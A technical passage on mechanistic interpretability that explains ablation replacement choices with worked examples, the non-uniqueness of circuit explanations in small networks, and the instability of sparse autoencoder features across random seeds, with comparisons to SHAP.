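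Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network through its internal parts, such as single units or attention heads. In a common test called ablation, they disable a part and measure how much the network's error rises. Later layers still take that part's output as input, so researchers have to supply a substitute value. They may use zero, the part's average output, or, in resampling, its output for another randomly chosen input.

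The layers after any point in a network form a function whose inputs are the outputs of the earlier parts. Choosing a replacement value for one part's output is the same problem as filling in a missing input in SHAP, and resampling corresponds to the marginal rule.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing a part's output with the constant that minimizes the error. They argue that a replacement can increase the error both by removing the information the part carried and by passing misleading information to later layers, which they call spoofing. No random replacement that is independent of the input can beat the best constant, because its expected error is an average over constants, none of which has a lower error than the best one.

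Three small examples show how much the replacement matters. In each, A is the output of the part to be removed, and the numbers are the mean squared change in the network's output:

| Network's output | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, where A is 4 or 6 | 26 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A², where A is −1 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A + (A − B)², where B is an exact copy of A | 4 | 4 | 14 | 2.56 |

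In the first row, A only moves by 1 from its mean, but replacing it with zero makes it look 26 times as important as replacing it with the mean does. In the second row, the sign of A doesn't affect the output, but A never takes its mean value of 0.

In the third row, A is standard normal and equals B for every real input, so the output is A. Removing A loses no information because B contains the same value, and replacing A with B would leave the output unchanged. But replacing A with any constant creates combinations in which A and B differ, and the squared term then distorts the output. The optimal constant reduces this distortion but doesn't eliminate it.

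Li and Janson note that some researchers choose replacements consistent with features of the input, which avoids disrupting the later layers. They say one such approach may be the best of the earlier measures where it can be constructed well. It resembles the conditional rule and requires similar knowledge of which values belong together.

### Is there one correct internal explanation?

Internal explanations are also not always unique. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied small perceptrons trained on logical functions, where they could list all the candidate explanations. They found that several circuits, meaning subsets of the network's parts, could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead of circuits, they found that several algorithms could match the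 same network, and that one algorithm could match different parts of it.

This differs from the Rashomon effect in the earlier sections, where different models made nearly the same predictions. Here the network stays fixed, and more than one explanation of it still meets the criteria for a good explanation. The experiment demonstrates this for very small networks. Applying the result to large language models is an extrapolation, since nobody can list all their candidate circuits.

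Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. If two circuits both predict a network's behaviour and allow an engineer to change it, they may be equally useful to her, but she would be wrong to call either one the mechanism.

Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. These are networks trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large learned list. Researchers often try to give each feature a meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds.

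Overlap depended on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders with a penalty on total activity were more stable than those that allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break down the model's activity but should not be read as a complete list of what the model uses.

The resemblance to unstable SHAP rankings is only an analogy, because the language model never changed in this experiment and the instability came from training the autoencoder that explains it. Explaining one fixed model with different SHAP background samples is a closer equivalent, but a larger background sample reduces that noise, whereas autoencoders trained with different seeds reach different solutions to the same training problem. The result also doesn't show that correlated activity inside the language model causes the differences, so the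 correlation thresholds and flip rates measured on tabular data can't be applied to autoencoder features.
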